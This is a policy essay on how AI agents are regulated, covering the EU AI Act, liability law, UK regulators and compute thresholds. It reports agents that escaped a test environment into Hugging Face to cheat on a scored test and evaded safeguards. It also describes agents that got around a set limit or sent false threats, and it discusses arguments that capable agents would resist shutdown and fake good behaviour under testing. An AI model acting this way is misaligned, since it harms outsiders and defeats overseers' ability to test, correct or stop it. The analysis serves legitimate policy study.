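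They overstate the difficulty a little. A test can count ordinary mistakes, such as when an agent gives a flat to the wrong family because it misread their income, or is wrong about which job applicants hold an accounting qualification. Such a test doesn't measure whether the agent makes good decisions when it has all the facts right, which is the harder part of the job for people too.

Robustness, the ability to keep working properly when conditions change, suits agents better as a standard. But the Act's drafters had technical faults in mind, and suggested backups and fail-safe plans. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of German petrol stations whose pricing software learned to keep margins high at drivers' expense. No component had failed, so a backup copy would presumably have done the same.

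Article 9 partly fills this gap by requiring providers to manage risks throughout a system's life, but it covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or by supplying technical information. It may not cover harm caused by a customer's agent interacting with other companies' agents. For this reason, *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* (Hacker and Holweg) proposes shifting oversight towards the "orchestration layer", where agents interact with one another.

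### A stop button and someone to press it

Under Article 14, people must be able to understand a high-risk system's limitations, monitor it, override its output and halt it with a "stop" button or something similar. These requirements assume that people can follow what an agent is doing as it happens and can stop or reverse it, which Gardhouse and colleagues call naive.

Stopping is the more realistic of the two. Article 14 provides for a person to do it. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that kill switches work only if someone has specified in advance which events should trigger them, but this is true only of automatic switches. A person's difficulty is noticing the problem in time. During the Hugging Face break-in, the agents averaged about five actions a minute, day and night. Nobody could have studied each one, but a supervisor might well have noticed that something was wrong.

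Some of an agent's actions can't be reversed. If the furniture shop's manager had pressed a stop button at midnight, the agent would have sent no more false threats, but the debtors would already have received the earlier ones. Article 14 requires the system to halt "in a safe state". A safe state is easier to picture for a robot arm than for an agent halfway through a series of payments.

Deployers have lighter duties than providers, although they decide which files and accounts an agent can reach. Under Article 26, they must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system, keep its logs and suspend it if a serious risk appears. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that providers must specify oversight measures that deployers don't have to implement.

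Article 13 requires the instructions for use to include the oversight measures, and Article 26 requires deployers to use the system according to those instructions. If the instructions say that someone must approve every rejection, a deployer that ignored them would be hard to defend. The main weakness is that the provider writes the instructions and has a commercial reason to keep them undemanding, since customers buy agents to save work. If the instructions require only a weekly check of the logs, the deployer has little more to do.

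Some deployers must also assess an AI system's effects on people's fundamental rights before they start using it. This duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. The accounting firm wouldn't have to assess its hiring agent this way. Even where the duty applies, Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that assessing an agent once or occasionally can keep up with changes in its behaviour.

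### Who investigates when an agent goes wrong?

National authorities generally enforce the rules on high-risk systems, while the AI Office enforces the rules on models. If the accounting firm's agent rejected every applicant over 50, the national authority would start with the system and the AI Office with the model, though the cause might be the model, the software company's settings, the firm's instructions or some combination. The provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident once it establishes a causal link to the system or a reasonable likelihood of one. Both are hard to judge when each company has only part of the evidence.

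The 2026 amendments partly solved this problem by having the AI Office supervise both the model and the system when the same company makes them. This should cover many of the most widely used agents, because the leading developers sell their own. Supervision is still split for agents that smaller companies build on someone else's model. For those, Gardhouse and colleagues suggest pooling information in the AI Office or another central body.

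They also question whether the AI Office has enough staff. It reportedly had 125 in late 2025, spread over six units, only some of which enforce the Act. The experts who led the drafting of the Code wanted 100 people in its AI safety unit alone. METR employs about 30 for much narrower work. The comparison is rough, since METR doesn't enforce laws, but it suggests how much specialist work the AI Office would need to do before it could challenge a developer's own test results.

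### Agents that never reach the market

Article 2 excludes research, testing and development from the Act until the provider puts the system or model on the market or into service. The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. A company's internal use of its own agents can be excluded in some cases and not in others.

"Putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use in the EU. If a developer in Paris finishes an agent and lets its recruiters use it on applicants, it is no longer testing the agent, and the rules on high-risk systems can apply. But AI companies also use agents internally to write code and run experiments. Annex III doesn't list those uses, and many of the largest developers do that work in the United States.

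The rules on models may reach further. Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its release and use. They must also secure their models against theft. This matters for a developer's internal agents because, as Gardhouse and colleagues warn, an attacker who hijacked them could use them as trusted insiders. A provider must notify the AI Office when it expects a model in training to cross the systemic-risk threshold. The Act's preamble exempts some models that a company uses only for internal processes, but states that those with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

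However, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release. OpenAI never meant to release the main model behind the Hugging Face break-in, so its lawyers could argue that the Act didn't cover that model. The exception for real-world tests wouldn't clearly defeat this argument, because it covers planned trials of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody had planned for the agents to leave the test environment.

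A regulator could reply that OpenAI already provides other systemic-risk models in the EU, and that legislators deliberately included the word "development" in Article 55. This reply is convincing for a model that a company is preparing to release, because the word would otherwise have very little effect. For a prototype that the company never intends to sell, the lawyers' argument is stronger, and only the preamble clearly supports the regulator.

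Even if the regulator won, it might not learn much, because under the Code a developer's detailed report on a model's tests and safeguards isn't due until the model reaches the market. A developer may never have to file that report for a model it only uses internally. The AI Office also couldn't fine providers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, about three weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

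## Can users and deployers be held responsible for what an agent does?

Much of the AI Act's trouble with agents comes from having to predict what a system will be used for before anyone uses it. Defenders of use-based regulation argue that this prediction is unnecessary if whoever puts an agent to work must answer for the result, whatever the agent decided. Firms would then choose their agents carefully and limit what those agents can do, without a regulator telling them how. How well this works depends on the type of liability, because each type requires a victim or a regulator to prove different things.

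### A boiler and a bakery

Suppose a landlord connects an agent to the heating in a block of flats with a bakery on the ground floor. He tells it to cut the energy bill by 15% but forbids it from setting any thermostat below 12°C. The agent can also edit the maintenance calendar, and in January it schedules a week-long boiler shutdown. The thermostats stay set to 12°C, but a pipe freezes and bursts, and the bakery floods. To help the heating engineers get in, the agent has sent them every tenant's door code, including codes for flats they have no reason to enter.

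| Basis of liability | What the baker or a regulator has to show | Does it help the landlord that nobody expected the shutdown? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The landlord owed the baker a duty of care and was careless, and this caused a foreseeable kind of damage | Sometimes |
| Vicarious liability | Someone who worked for the landlord committed a wrong in the course of the job | No, but the rule covers people and not software |
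| Strict liability | The landlord's agent caused the damage | No |
| Outcome-based duty | The landlord failed to achieve a result that the law requires, such as keeping tenants' data secure | In theory, no |

The baker would most naturally sue for negligence. As with the Law Commission's household robot, he doesn't have to show that the landlord foresaw this particular shutdown, since anyone can foresee that an unheated building may flood in January. Carelessness is harder to prove. The landlord set a minimum temperature, so the baker would have to argue that a reasonable landlord would also have kept the agent out of the calendar or checked its bookings. The landlord and his software supplier hold the records that might prove this.

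A law firm's note, FKKS's *Agentic AI Part II*, suggests that negligence may become the main basis for claims over agents because it is flexible and depends on the facts of each case. What counts as reasonable care will also change as people learn how agents fail. *Position*, a 2024 paper on liability for AI agents, proposes using existing research to work out which harms are foreseeable and which precautions are reasonable. Under that approach, a software company in 2026 would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen an agent with a numerical target getting around a restriction. A small landlord might still succeed with that argument, because courts don't expect landlords to read machine-learning papers.

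English and American courts usually reject negligence claims for purely financial loss unless the two sides had some special relationship. The furniture shop's debtors would therefore probably have to rely on consumer law.

Vicarious liability would make the landlord pay for a caretaker's careless booking, but in English law it doesn't cover a booking made by an AI agent. A legislature could extend it to software without giving software rights. Jones Walker, another law firm, describes a paper in which Gervais and Nay argue that the law can attribute an AI system's conduct to a person or company without treating the system as a legal person. A court would then ask whether the booking would have been careless if a caretaker had made it.

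Srinivasan (2026), in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, objects that vicarious liability requires a principal who authorised the agent's specific actions, and that this fails when one company's agent calls on another's. She overstates the requirement, since employers can be liable even for acts they have forbidden if those acts are closely enough connected with the job. But she is right that the chain of agents may be hard to trace. If the landlord's agent had recruited a scheduling agent from another company, the landlord and the baker might never have found out.

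### Paying without fault

Under strict liability, the landlord would have to pay no matter how careful he had been. Courts have long applied this rule to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting. The forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes applying it to anyone who runs a model, including a private individual who runs DeepSeek at home, and extending it to criminal law. The post predicts that AI companies would then invest much more in safeguards.

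There is a decent argument for strict liability, at least in civil law. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, observes that AI decisions, like human ones, are imperfect, so wider use will inevitably cause some harm. Some of that harm will happen even when people are careful, and someone has to bear the cost. It seems fairer to charge the landlord, who wanted the lower energy bill, than the baker, who had nothing to gain. Strict liability also gives the landlord a reason to ask whether he needs the agent at all, whereas in a negligence case the court mostly considers how carefully he used it.

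But the landlord can't inspect or repair the model, so he might be paying for somebody else's mistake. The threat of unlimited damages could also deter him from using a system that wastes less fuel and usually works well. And the baker would still have to prove that the agent caused the flood, which is easy with a single boiler but hard when several companies' agents have acted on one another's messages.

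In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Ryan Calo says American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if the courts regard AI as socially useful. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive goes further. It covers software, including AI, that goes on the market after 9 December 2026, and claimants don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. They still have to prove a defect, and a court would have to decide whether an agent that cut the energy bill as instructed was defective.

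### The failed defence of the Dutch tax authority

The door codes may cause the landlord more legal trouble than the flood. Under the GDPR, which the UK kept a version of after leaving the EU, the "controller" is whoever decides why and how to process personal data. The controller must achieve certain results, such as using no more data than necessary, and must be able to show that it has. In principle, a regulator doesn't have to prove that the landlord was careless. Reed and colleagues argue that he couldn't blame the agent either, because his decision to use it was a decision about how to process the data.

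The Dutch tax authority similarly failed to escape responsibility by blaming its discriminatory scoring system. It had pursued families for repayments that ruined many of them, and Reed and colleagues report that it attributed the discrimination to a poorly understood AI model. A parliamentary inquiry agreed with the data protection regulator that this was no excuse. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and the regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million that December.

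The case strongly supports holding deployers responsible, but it is less informative about agents. The software produced scores, while officials set the policy, sent the demands and refused to listen to the families. A court or regulator therefore had many human decisions to examine. There might not have been as many if an agent had chosen to look for fraud as a way of cutting the benefits bill.

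Regulators have been just as strict with companies that build their own systems. Italy's data protection authority temporarily banned ChatGPT in March 2023 because it included personal data in its answers without a legal basis. Regulators in four countries held Clearview AI responsible for software that had collected more than three billion images of faces. In both cases the same company built and ran the system, so regulators did not have to decide whether the developer or the deployer was responsible.

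### What British regulators expect

The UK has no general AI statute, so its regulators apply the laws they already enforce. In March 2026, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, published guidance for businesses called *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*. Under the guidance, a business is responsible for an agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed the agent. The CMA can fine offenders up to 10% of their worldwide turnover.

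This is close to vicarious liability, which English courts don't apply to software. If the furniture shop were in Britain, the CMA could act on the false threats without finding anyone who intended them. The guidance explains binding consumer law but, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) points out, isn't legally binding itself.

The CMA's practical advice is less convincing. The CMA wants a human "actively checking that the AI agent is making correct decisions", and wants firms to fix problems especially quickly when an agent deals with large numbers of people. To stop the emails in time, the furniture shop would have had to step in before anyone was up. Only limits set in advance could have prevented them, but the guidance concentrates on training, testing and review.

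On 30 October, the CMA and the regulators for data protection, finance and communications issued a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), explaining how existing law applies to personal agents, which act on behalf of consumers. The four regulators cooperate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). According to Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*, a DRCF foresight paper makes clear that no UK regulator will accept "my agent did it" as a defence. But the DRCF also concedes, in a passage which the law firm Wiggin quotes, that autonomy and cascading errors "may make it harder to establish responsibility". Regulators may therefore struggle to work out which company to pursue, even when they reject that defence.

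The four regulators wrote to ministers on 16 November. Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, quotes their complaint that firms' engagement "has not been consistently early or open". He adds that, as far as he knows, no senior figure in government has published a position on agents that use public services on citizens' behalf.

### Questions for the developers

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, had by then begun to question AI developers. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) quotes a warning from Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance". *AI代理自主性惹議 英國監管機構要求十大開發商強化數據保護* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, reports that the ICO sent enquiries about testing and deployment to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute.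 Reports that agents had evaded safeguards and got into outside systems such as Hugging Face prompted the enquiries.

The ICO also gave organisations until 20 November to submit evidence on how they control agents, which will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. One of the six themes was who counts as the controller (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*), which suggests that this question is less settled than Reed and colleagues' argument implies.

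Heaton (2026), in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*, tells businesses that responsibility lies mostly with them rather than with the company that built the tool. This advice is sound for the landlord but doesn't fit someone who uses Meta's personal agent, Muse, to organise a holiday, because data protection law exempts purely household activities. When Muse reached the UK in November, the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) made Meta responsible for the product's compliance, "like any organisation developing or deploying AI agents". Meta also agreed to voluntary monitoring and reporting, so the ICO can follow the product's development without waiting for complaints.

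In finance, a named individual may be responsible as well as the firm. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can penalise senior managers personally for failures in their areas, which gives them a strong reason to ask what an agent can do before they approve it. But the FCA's Mills Review, a 2026 study of AI in retail finance, warns that regulators may be unable to identify who was responsible for an AI system's decision, or that the responsible person may lack meaningful control. Reed and colleagues report that the review leaves this problem to future reform of liability law. The review also recommends that the FCA use AI agents to supervise firms, partly to find harm that spreads through shared models and that no single firm can see.

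The FCA published its expectations, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), on 24 November without waiting for that reform. They address technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. O’Hanlon (2026), in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*, reports that the FCA believes agents need clear limits to protect consumers.

### "The AI did it" in court

American courts dealt with a version of this excuse long before there were AI agents. In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), an insurer's computer had reinstated a lapsed policy, and the insurer tried to disown the decision. A federal appeals court held the insurer to the reinstatement, reasoning that computers do only what their programmers direct. "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault," the judges wrote. That reasoning fits an AI agent poorly, since nobody directed the landlord's agent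 to the calendar, but the result could still be justified because the company chose to let a machine decide.

In 2024, Air Canada suggested to a Canadian tribunal that its website chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and awarded about C$800 to a customer whom the chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. It relied on ordinary negligence, finding that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

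Some US states have since passed laws that stop defendants from blaming the AI. Under a 2024 Utah law, a business accused of breaking certain consumer laws can't defend itself by saying that generative AI made the statement or carried out the act. California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, covers civil claims more generally. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the system caused the harm autonomously.

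The California law does less than its supporters might hope, because defendants can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or blame one another. The baker would also still have to prove that someone was careless. Srinivasan complains that the law doesn't specify which company loses the defence when three companies' systems interact. The wording seems to take the defence away from all three, but it sets no rule for dividing the damages among them.

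A deployer's software supplier may also be a defendant. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday, alleging that its screening tools discriminated against him when he applied for jobs with its customers. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let the case continue on the theory that employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday. She warned that distinguishing software from human decision-makers "would potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era". The ruling didn't establish that Workday had discriminated. It also depended on Workday's part in hiring, and a company that sells a general-purpose model is less directly involved in such decisions.

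Two recent articles on the legal website Just Security conclude that the law still falls short. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) proposes three changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. In December, *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) found essential gaps, especially in the liability of model developers. These gaps affect deployers too, because a deployer that can't recover money from the developer may have to pay for a flaw that only the developer could have fixed.

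### How an absolute duty softens

Reed and colleagues explain why an outcome-based duty is weaker in practice than a defender of use-based regulation would want. Under such a duty, the reason for a failure is supposed to be irrelevant. But regulators publish guidance on how to comply, and their enforcement policies often state or imply that a firm that followed the guidance only has to put things right for the future. The guidance is mostly about governance, meaning that firms should identify risks, add safeguards, watch for failures and improve. Since no governance system removes every risk, a regulator finds it hard to justify a severe penalty for an isolated failure. Reed and colleagues call the resulting standard "due diligence", which is stricter than reasonable care but some way short of an absolute duty.

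A landlord with good paperwork might therefore get only a warning about the door codes. This leniency is often sensible, because a heavy fine for every slip would lead firms to avoid agents or hide mistakes. But it means deployers answer mainly for how well they prepared, and preparing is difficult when they lack knowledge and control. The ICO's policy is to use stronger powers as problems become more frequent or severe. That works when an employee's bad habit develops over months, but an agent can create a pattern of problems overnight.

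Overlapping laws also give firms more reason not to monitor their agents closely. Suppose a bank checks its lending agent for bias because the FCA expects it to, and finds some. Reed and colleagues point out that one such finding could expose a firm under financial rules, the GDPR and the AI Act at once. Regulators can weaken this incentive by giving credit to firms that report themselves, as the ICO does, and by requiring records that firms can't edit without detection. *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (Rijo, 2026) lists tamper-evident logs among the subjects of the ICO's questions.

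### When the deployer can't pay

Bankruptcy limits a firm's losses to what it owns. Suppose a two-person company with $100,000 in assets runs an agent that has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $50 million in damage. The expected damage is $50,000 a year, so a safeguard that removes the risk for $10,000 a year is well worth buying. But the company's own expected loss is at most $100 a year, so it has no financial reason to buy the safeguard, even under strict liability with perfect enforcement.

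Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and it is much older than AI. Cheap agents may make it worse, because a tiny firm can now do things that once took a large staff. The problem also weakens the forum post's claim that companies couldn't escape liability by using open models. The person who runs DeepSeek at home would be liable for a catastrophe but unable to pay for it. Compulsory insurance helps if insurers can estimate the risk and are willing to cover it.

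The Dutch government could at least pay, and its compensation scheme has cost billions of euros. But by the time families received anything, many had spent years in debt, and some had lost their homes or marriages. Liability is most useful before harm occurs, when the prospect of paying makes someone more careful. It is a poor substitute for stopping the agent in time when the harm can't be reversed.

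### Nobody at the wheel

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company answer for one kind of machine that acts without human commands, the self-driving car. The company asks the government to authorise the car. To pass the test for authorisation, the car must be able to drive safely and legally in particular places and conditions, with nobody watching the road in order to intervene. The government's safety principles must aim for a standard at least as high as that of "careful and competent human drivers". The company becomes an "authorised self-driving entity", which must be of good repute and in good financial standing, and must make sure that the car continues to meet the test.

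While the car drives itself, the person in the driving seat, called the user-in-charge, commits no offence through the way it drives. If the car runs a red light, the authorities can fine the company or withdraw its authorisation. The user remains responsible for matters such as insurance. If the car is about to meet conditions it can't handle, it issues a "transition demand", which gives the user a set time to take over. The immunity ends when that time is up, but the car must still be able to cope safely if the user doesn't respond. On journeys with no user-in-charge, a licensed operator oversees the car.

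The Act also makes it a crime for the company to give false safety information or withhold information it should disclose, which gives it less reason to stay ignorant or silent. People injured by the car don't have to prove any of this to be compensated. An Act of 2018 requires the car's insurer to pay them, and the insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. In 2025 the government planned to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027, so its results are still unknown.

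Interface, a think tank, considers the Act a valuable parallel for AI agents and says liability shifts once vehicles reach certain levels of autonomy. More precisely, it shifts once the government has authorised the vehicle, so a manufacturer can't free its customers from responsibility, or gain a selling point, just by calling a car autonomous. The same should apply to agents, since otherwise users would get the most legal protection from the least supervised agents.

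Several parts of the scheme don't depend on driving. Legislators could require an identifiable company with enough money to pay claims to take responsibility for an agent, and compulsory insurance would help victims of deployers who can't pay. An agent could also issue something like a transition demand, which would give a person enough time to understand the problem and trigger a safe default if nobody answers. The furniture shop's clerk had 90 seconds for each letter, with no such demand or default.

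The immunity suits some users better than others. A consumer who asks a personal agent to book a holiday is in much the same position as the user-in-charge, and it would be unrealistic to expect her to check every step. The landlord, by contrast, runs a business, profits from the agent and decided which systems it could reach. Giving him immunity would take away his reason to keep the agent out of the calendar, and few other people have one.

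The test for authorising self-driving cars is much harder to copy for general-purpose agents. All drivers do roughly the same job under the same traffic laws, so millions of human drivers provide a comparison, and crashes are easy to notice and count. An agent sold for "all your office work" has no such benchmark, and its worst mistakes may stay hidden for months. It also has more ways to reach its goal. A self-driving car that is running late can't arrange to close the road to other traffic, but the landlord's agent did something similar with the boiler.

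A legislature could still use the model for agents with one well-defined job. It might authorise a debt-collection agent to write to people about undisputed debts, with no power to change due dates or start lawsuits. The software company would have to show, on thousands of simulated accounts, that the agent broke the law no more often than competent human collectors. The company would then be responsible for the wording of the letters, and the furniture shop for supplying the right names and amounts. This would still be use-based regulation, because debt collection would trigger the rules, but the main duty would fall on the company that built the system. The general office agent might do hundreds of jobs, including some it had given itself, and the government would have to write a separate test for each one.

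## Should a model's capabilities decide which rules apply?

Capability-based rules start from tests of what a model can do. An expert can test whether the model inside a general office agent can break into a bank's network, although nobody can test the agent on every job it might give itself. The argument for these rules is that if a system can do grave harm without anyone asking, a law that applies only once users' intentions are known may come too late, so the rule should apply once the system has the ability.

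Governments already regulate some dangerous things this way. An American laboratory that keeps anthrax has to register with the government, whatever its scientists plan to do with it. Anthrax is easy to identify, but somebody has to estimate a model's abilities, and those can grow when a customer connects the model to better tools.

### From frontier models to long-term planners

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made an early and influential case for rules on models. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They wanted special rules for "frontier" models, meaning general models whose abilities could seriously threaten public safety. Their examples of dangerous abilities included helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, hacking on a catastrophic scale, and evading human control through deception. They argued that such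 abilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed, that developers struggle to prevent harm once a model is widely used, and that models can spread quickly beyond the reach of any safeguard.

The word "could" in that definition matters because Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to assess risks before release, so the rules had to apply before anyone knew whether a model was dangerous. They suggested starting with models trained on a very large amount of computing power, and conceded that their definition wasn't precise enough for a statute.

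Anderljung and colleagues also left out narrow models, such as a drug-discovery system that found more than 40,000 candidates when researchers used it to search for toxic molecules. The group thought more targeted laws might suit such systems better, because anyone who builds one intends the harm or at least foresees it.

Several of the dangers on their list involved a malicious user. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a short article in Science, were concerned with systems that don't need one. They wrote about "long-term planning agents", meaning algorithms designed to make plans and to prefer whichever plan better serves a given goal over a long period. In an interview with the Center for AI Policy, Michael Cohen gave agents trained by reinforcement learning as the central example. In this kind of training, the system tries things out and training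 strengthens whatever earns a reward, usually a score. Simplified, the argument has four steps:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent of this kind will be extremely good at getting reward.
2. People can withhold the reward, for instance by switching the agent off.
3. The surest way to keep the reward coming is therefore to stop people from interfering.
4. An agent that is able to do this probably will.

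Testing may not reveal the danger. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from the Berkeley research centre where Cohen worked, explains that to learn whether an agent would escape, testers have to give it a chance to escape. A real chance could cause the disaster, but a clever enough agent may notice a fake one and behave well until its release. Cohen expects tricking agents to work for a while and then fail, perhaps after hundreds of papers have reported success. He and his colleagues conclude that nobody should be allowed to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

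The argument depends heavily on what reinforcement learning produces. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that has earned a reward, but the agent won't necessarily want the reward itself. Cohen grants that many people would refuse to enter a machine that gave them any experience they asked for. He also grants that nobody understands the brain well enough to explain why these people differ from the agents he describes.

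The Hugging Face break-in offers Cohen some support. OpenAI's agents escaped mainly to cheat on a scored test, so the test itself put outsiders at risk. But the agents carried on for days without improving their scores, which a pure reward-seeker wouldn't do, and they left plenty of evidence behind. Tests can evidently still expose dangerous behaviour in current models. This doesn't refute Cohen's claim, which is about agents that are better at recognising a test.

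Cohen's proposed exemption for systems that purely imitate people would now cover few leading models, if any. He would let developers build such systems, however capable they become, because he expects them to act much as people do. In September 2024 he thought that chatbots owed most of their strength to imitating human text and were only weak reinforcement learners. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, reports that about 20% of R1's training computation was used on a later phase meant to improve its reasoning.

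Cohen accepts that a ban would stop some harmless systems, and he would relax it once scientists could show that an agent was safe. He suggested drawing the line by listing the abilities an agent would need to escape, then estimating the computing power needed to train an agent with those abilities. He acknowledged that the estimate would be rough, and said the safe limit might be 10 to the "20 something" operations, or "maybe 10 to the 30 something".

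### Counting operations

Legislators have had to choose an actual number. To see what it measures, suppose a company trains a language model with N parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, on D tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, or 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, or 4N. The total training compute, C, is therefore approximately:

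C = 6ND

With 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The same model can be on different sides of different legal lines:

| Threshold | Where it applies | What it indicates | The example model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | EU guidelines | The model is probably general-purpose | Above |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act | The law presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk | Above |
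| 10²⁶ FLOP | California's SB 53 | The model counts as a "frontier model" | Below |

The lowest threshold is only an indicator, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* applies it to models that can generate language or turn text into images or video. California's threshold counts the computing used for later fine-tuning and modifications, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Each threshold is at least ten times the next lowest, so small errors in the formula seldom matter.

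Erben and colleagues checked the formula on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model close in size to the example. The formula gave 3.8 × 10²⁵, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a more detailed calculation. For models that use only part of their network for each token, N should include only the parameters in use.

A regulator can check the answer against a second estimate, made by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and the share of peak speed they achieved. Meta trained Llama on 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of peak speed, that cluster would take about nine weeks to train the example model. Erben and colleagues would ask developers for both estimates and treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence that something is wrong.

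The main advantage of compute is that a developer can estimate it before training begins. A compute threshold also spares small companies, since training a model at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations cost roughly $7 million by a 2024 estimate. But models don't change abruptly at that threshold. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Legal definitions that rely on several layers of proxies tend to stray from their purpose.

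The EU's AI Act allows exceptions to its training-compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) proposes designating ESM3, a protein-design model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and ESM3 would have exceeded it.

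### What the count leaves out

Sara Hooker, who co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation* with 23 others, became a prominent critic of compute thresholds the following year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her as calling fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She objects, among other things, that they don't account for what happens after training.

Many models now reason at length before they answer, or produce several answers and keep the best. This uses computing power at run time and can make a model much more capable without adding to the computing power used in training. Ansari (2026) finds in *Beyond Training* that the EU's threshold, Biden's order and the UK's emerging approach all ignore run-time computing. He suggests that a capability that would otherwise need 10²⁶ FLOP of training might need only 10²⁴ if the model reasons for longer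 or makes repeated attempts. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but they show how a model could stay far below every threshold on systemic risk.

Adding run-time computing to the total wouldn't help. If the example model reasoned for a million tokens, it would use about 8 × 10¹⁷ operations, or one forty-five-millionth of the number used to train it. That reasoning might determine whether the model solved a problem, yet it would barely change the total. A law would need either a separate rule for run-time computing or a test that gave the model plenty of time to reason.

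Erben and colleagues reply that customers decide how much run-time computing to buy, so it doesn't belong in a threshold for developers. This was a better answer when reasoning techniques were mostly add-ons, but developers now train models specifically to reason and sell them on that basis. Erben and colleagues would count run-time techniques that are part of training, but that still leaves out the reasoning a model does when customers use it.

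Tools cause a similar problem. Ansari points out that a fairly modest model can become a powerful agent when someone gives it memory, software to operate and a way to keep trying. A small company that has never trained a model may do this, and the model's developer may not know.

Developers also keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that it falls by a factor of between three and 60 each year. A capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to reach today would take 10²⁵ in just over two years at the slowest rate, or in less than seven months at the fastest. A developer can also train a small model on a large one's answers, or fine-tune an existing model, typically with less than 1% of the original training compute.

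The Commission's power to designate smaller models is the EU's main answer to this. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, doubts that it will be enough in practice. Because the AI Office can't evaluate every general-purpose model, he expects the compute threshold to matter more than the word "presumption" suggests. Regulators can monitor a few well-known companies without a formal trigger, but this gets harder if reasoning and efficient training allow many more companies to build advanced models.

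### Turning a test result into a legal trigger

A legislature could measure capability directly instead of using compute as a substitute. Biden's executive order tried to do this in addition to setting a compute threshold. It covered models that showed, or could easily be modified to show, high performance at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception. Developers couldn't escape the definition by adding safeguards, such as training a model to refuse these tasks. But the order didn't specify what counted as high performance, and the reporting duties were to depend on compute until the Commerce Department worked out the technical conditions.

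AI developers' own safety policies are somewhat more specific. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model's hacking ability is "High" if, for example, the model can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is "Critical" if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing a model rated High, and must also have them during development if the rating is Critical. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published similar policies. A legislature could borrow the wording but shouldn't rely on the policies, because companies can rewrite them. OpenAI's framework also allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

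To make "reasonably well-defended" enforceable, an official or a standards body has to choose the test networks, the pass mark and the test conditions. The conditions can determine whether the law applies. Suppose it covers any model with at least an even chance of breaking into a standard test network, and a model succeeds on one attempt in ten. The model is far below the mark if testers allow one attempt, but with ten independent attempts its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, so the law applies. Ten attempts are probably more realistic, because an agent can keep trying until it succeeds.

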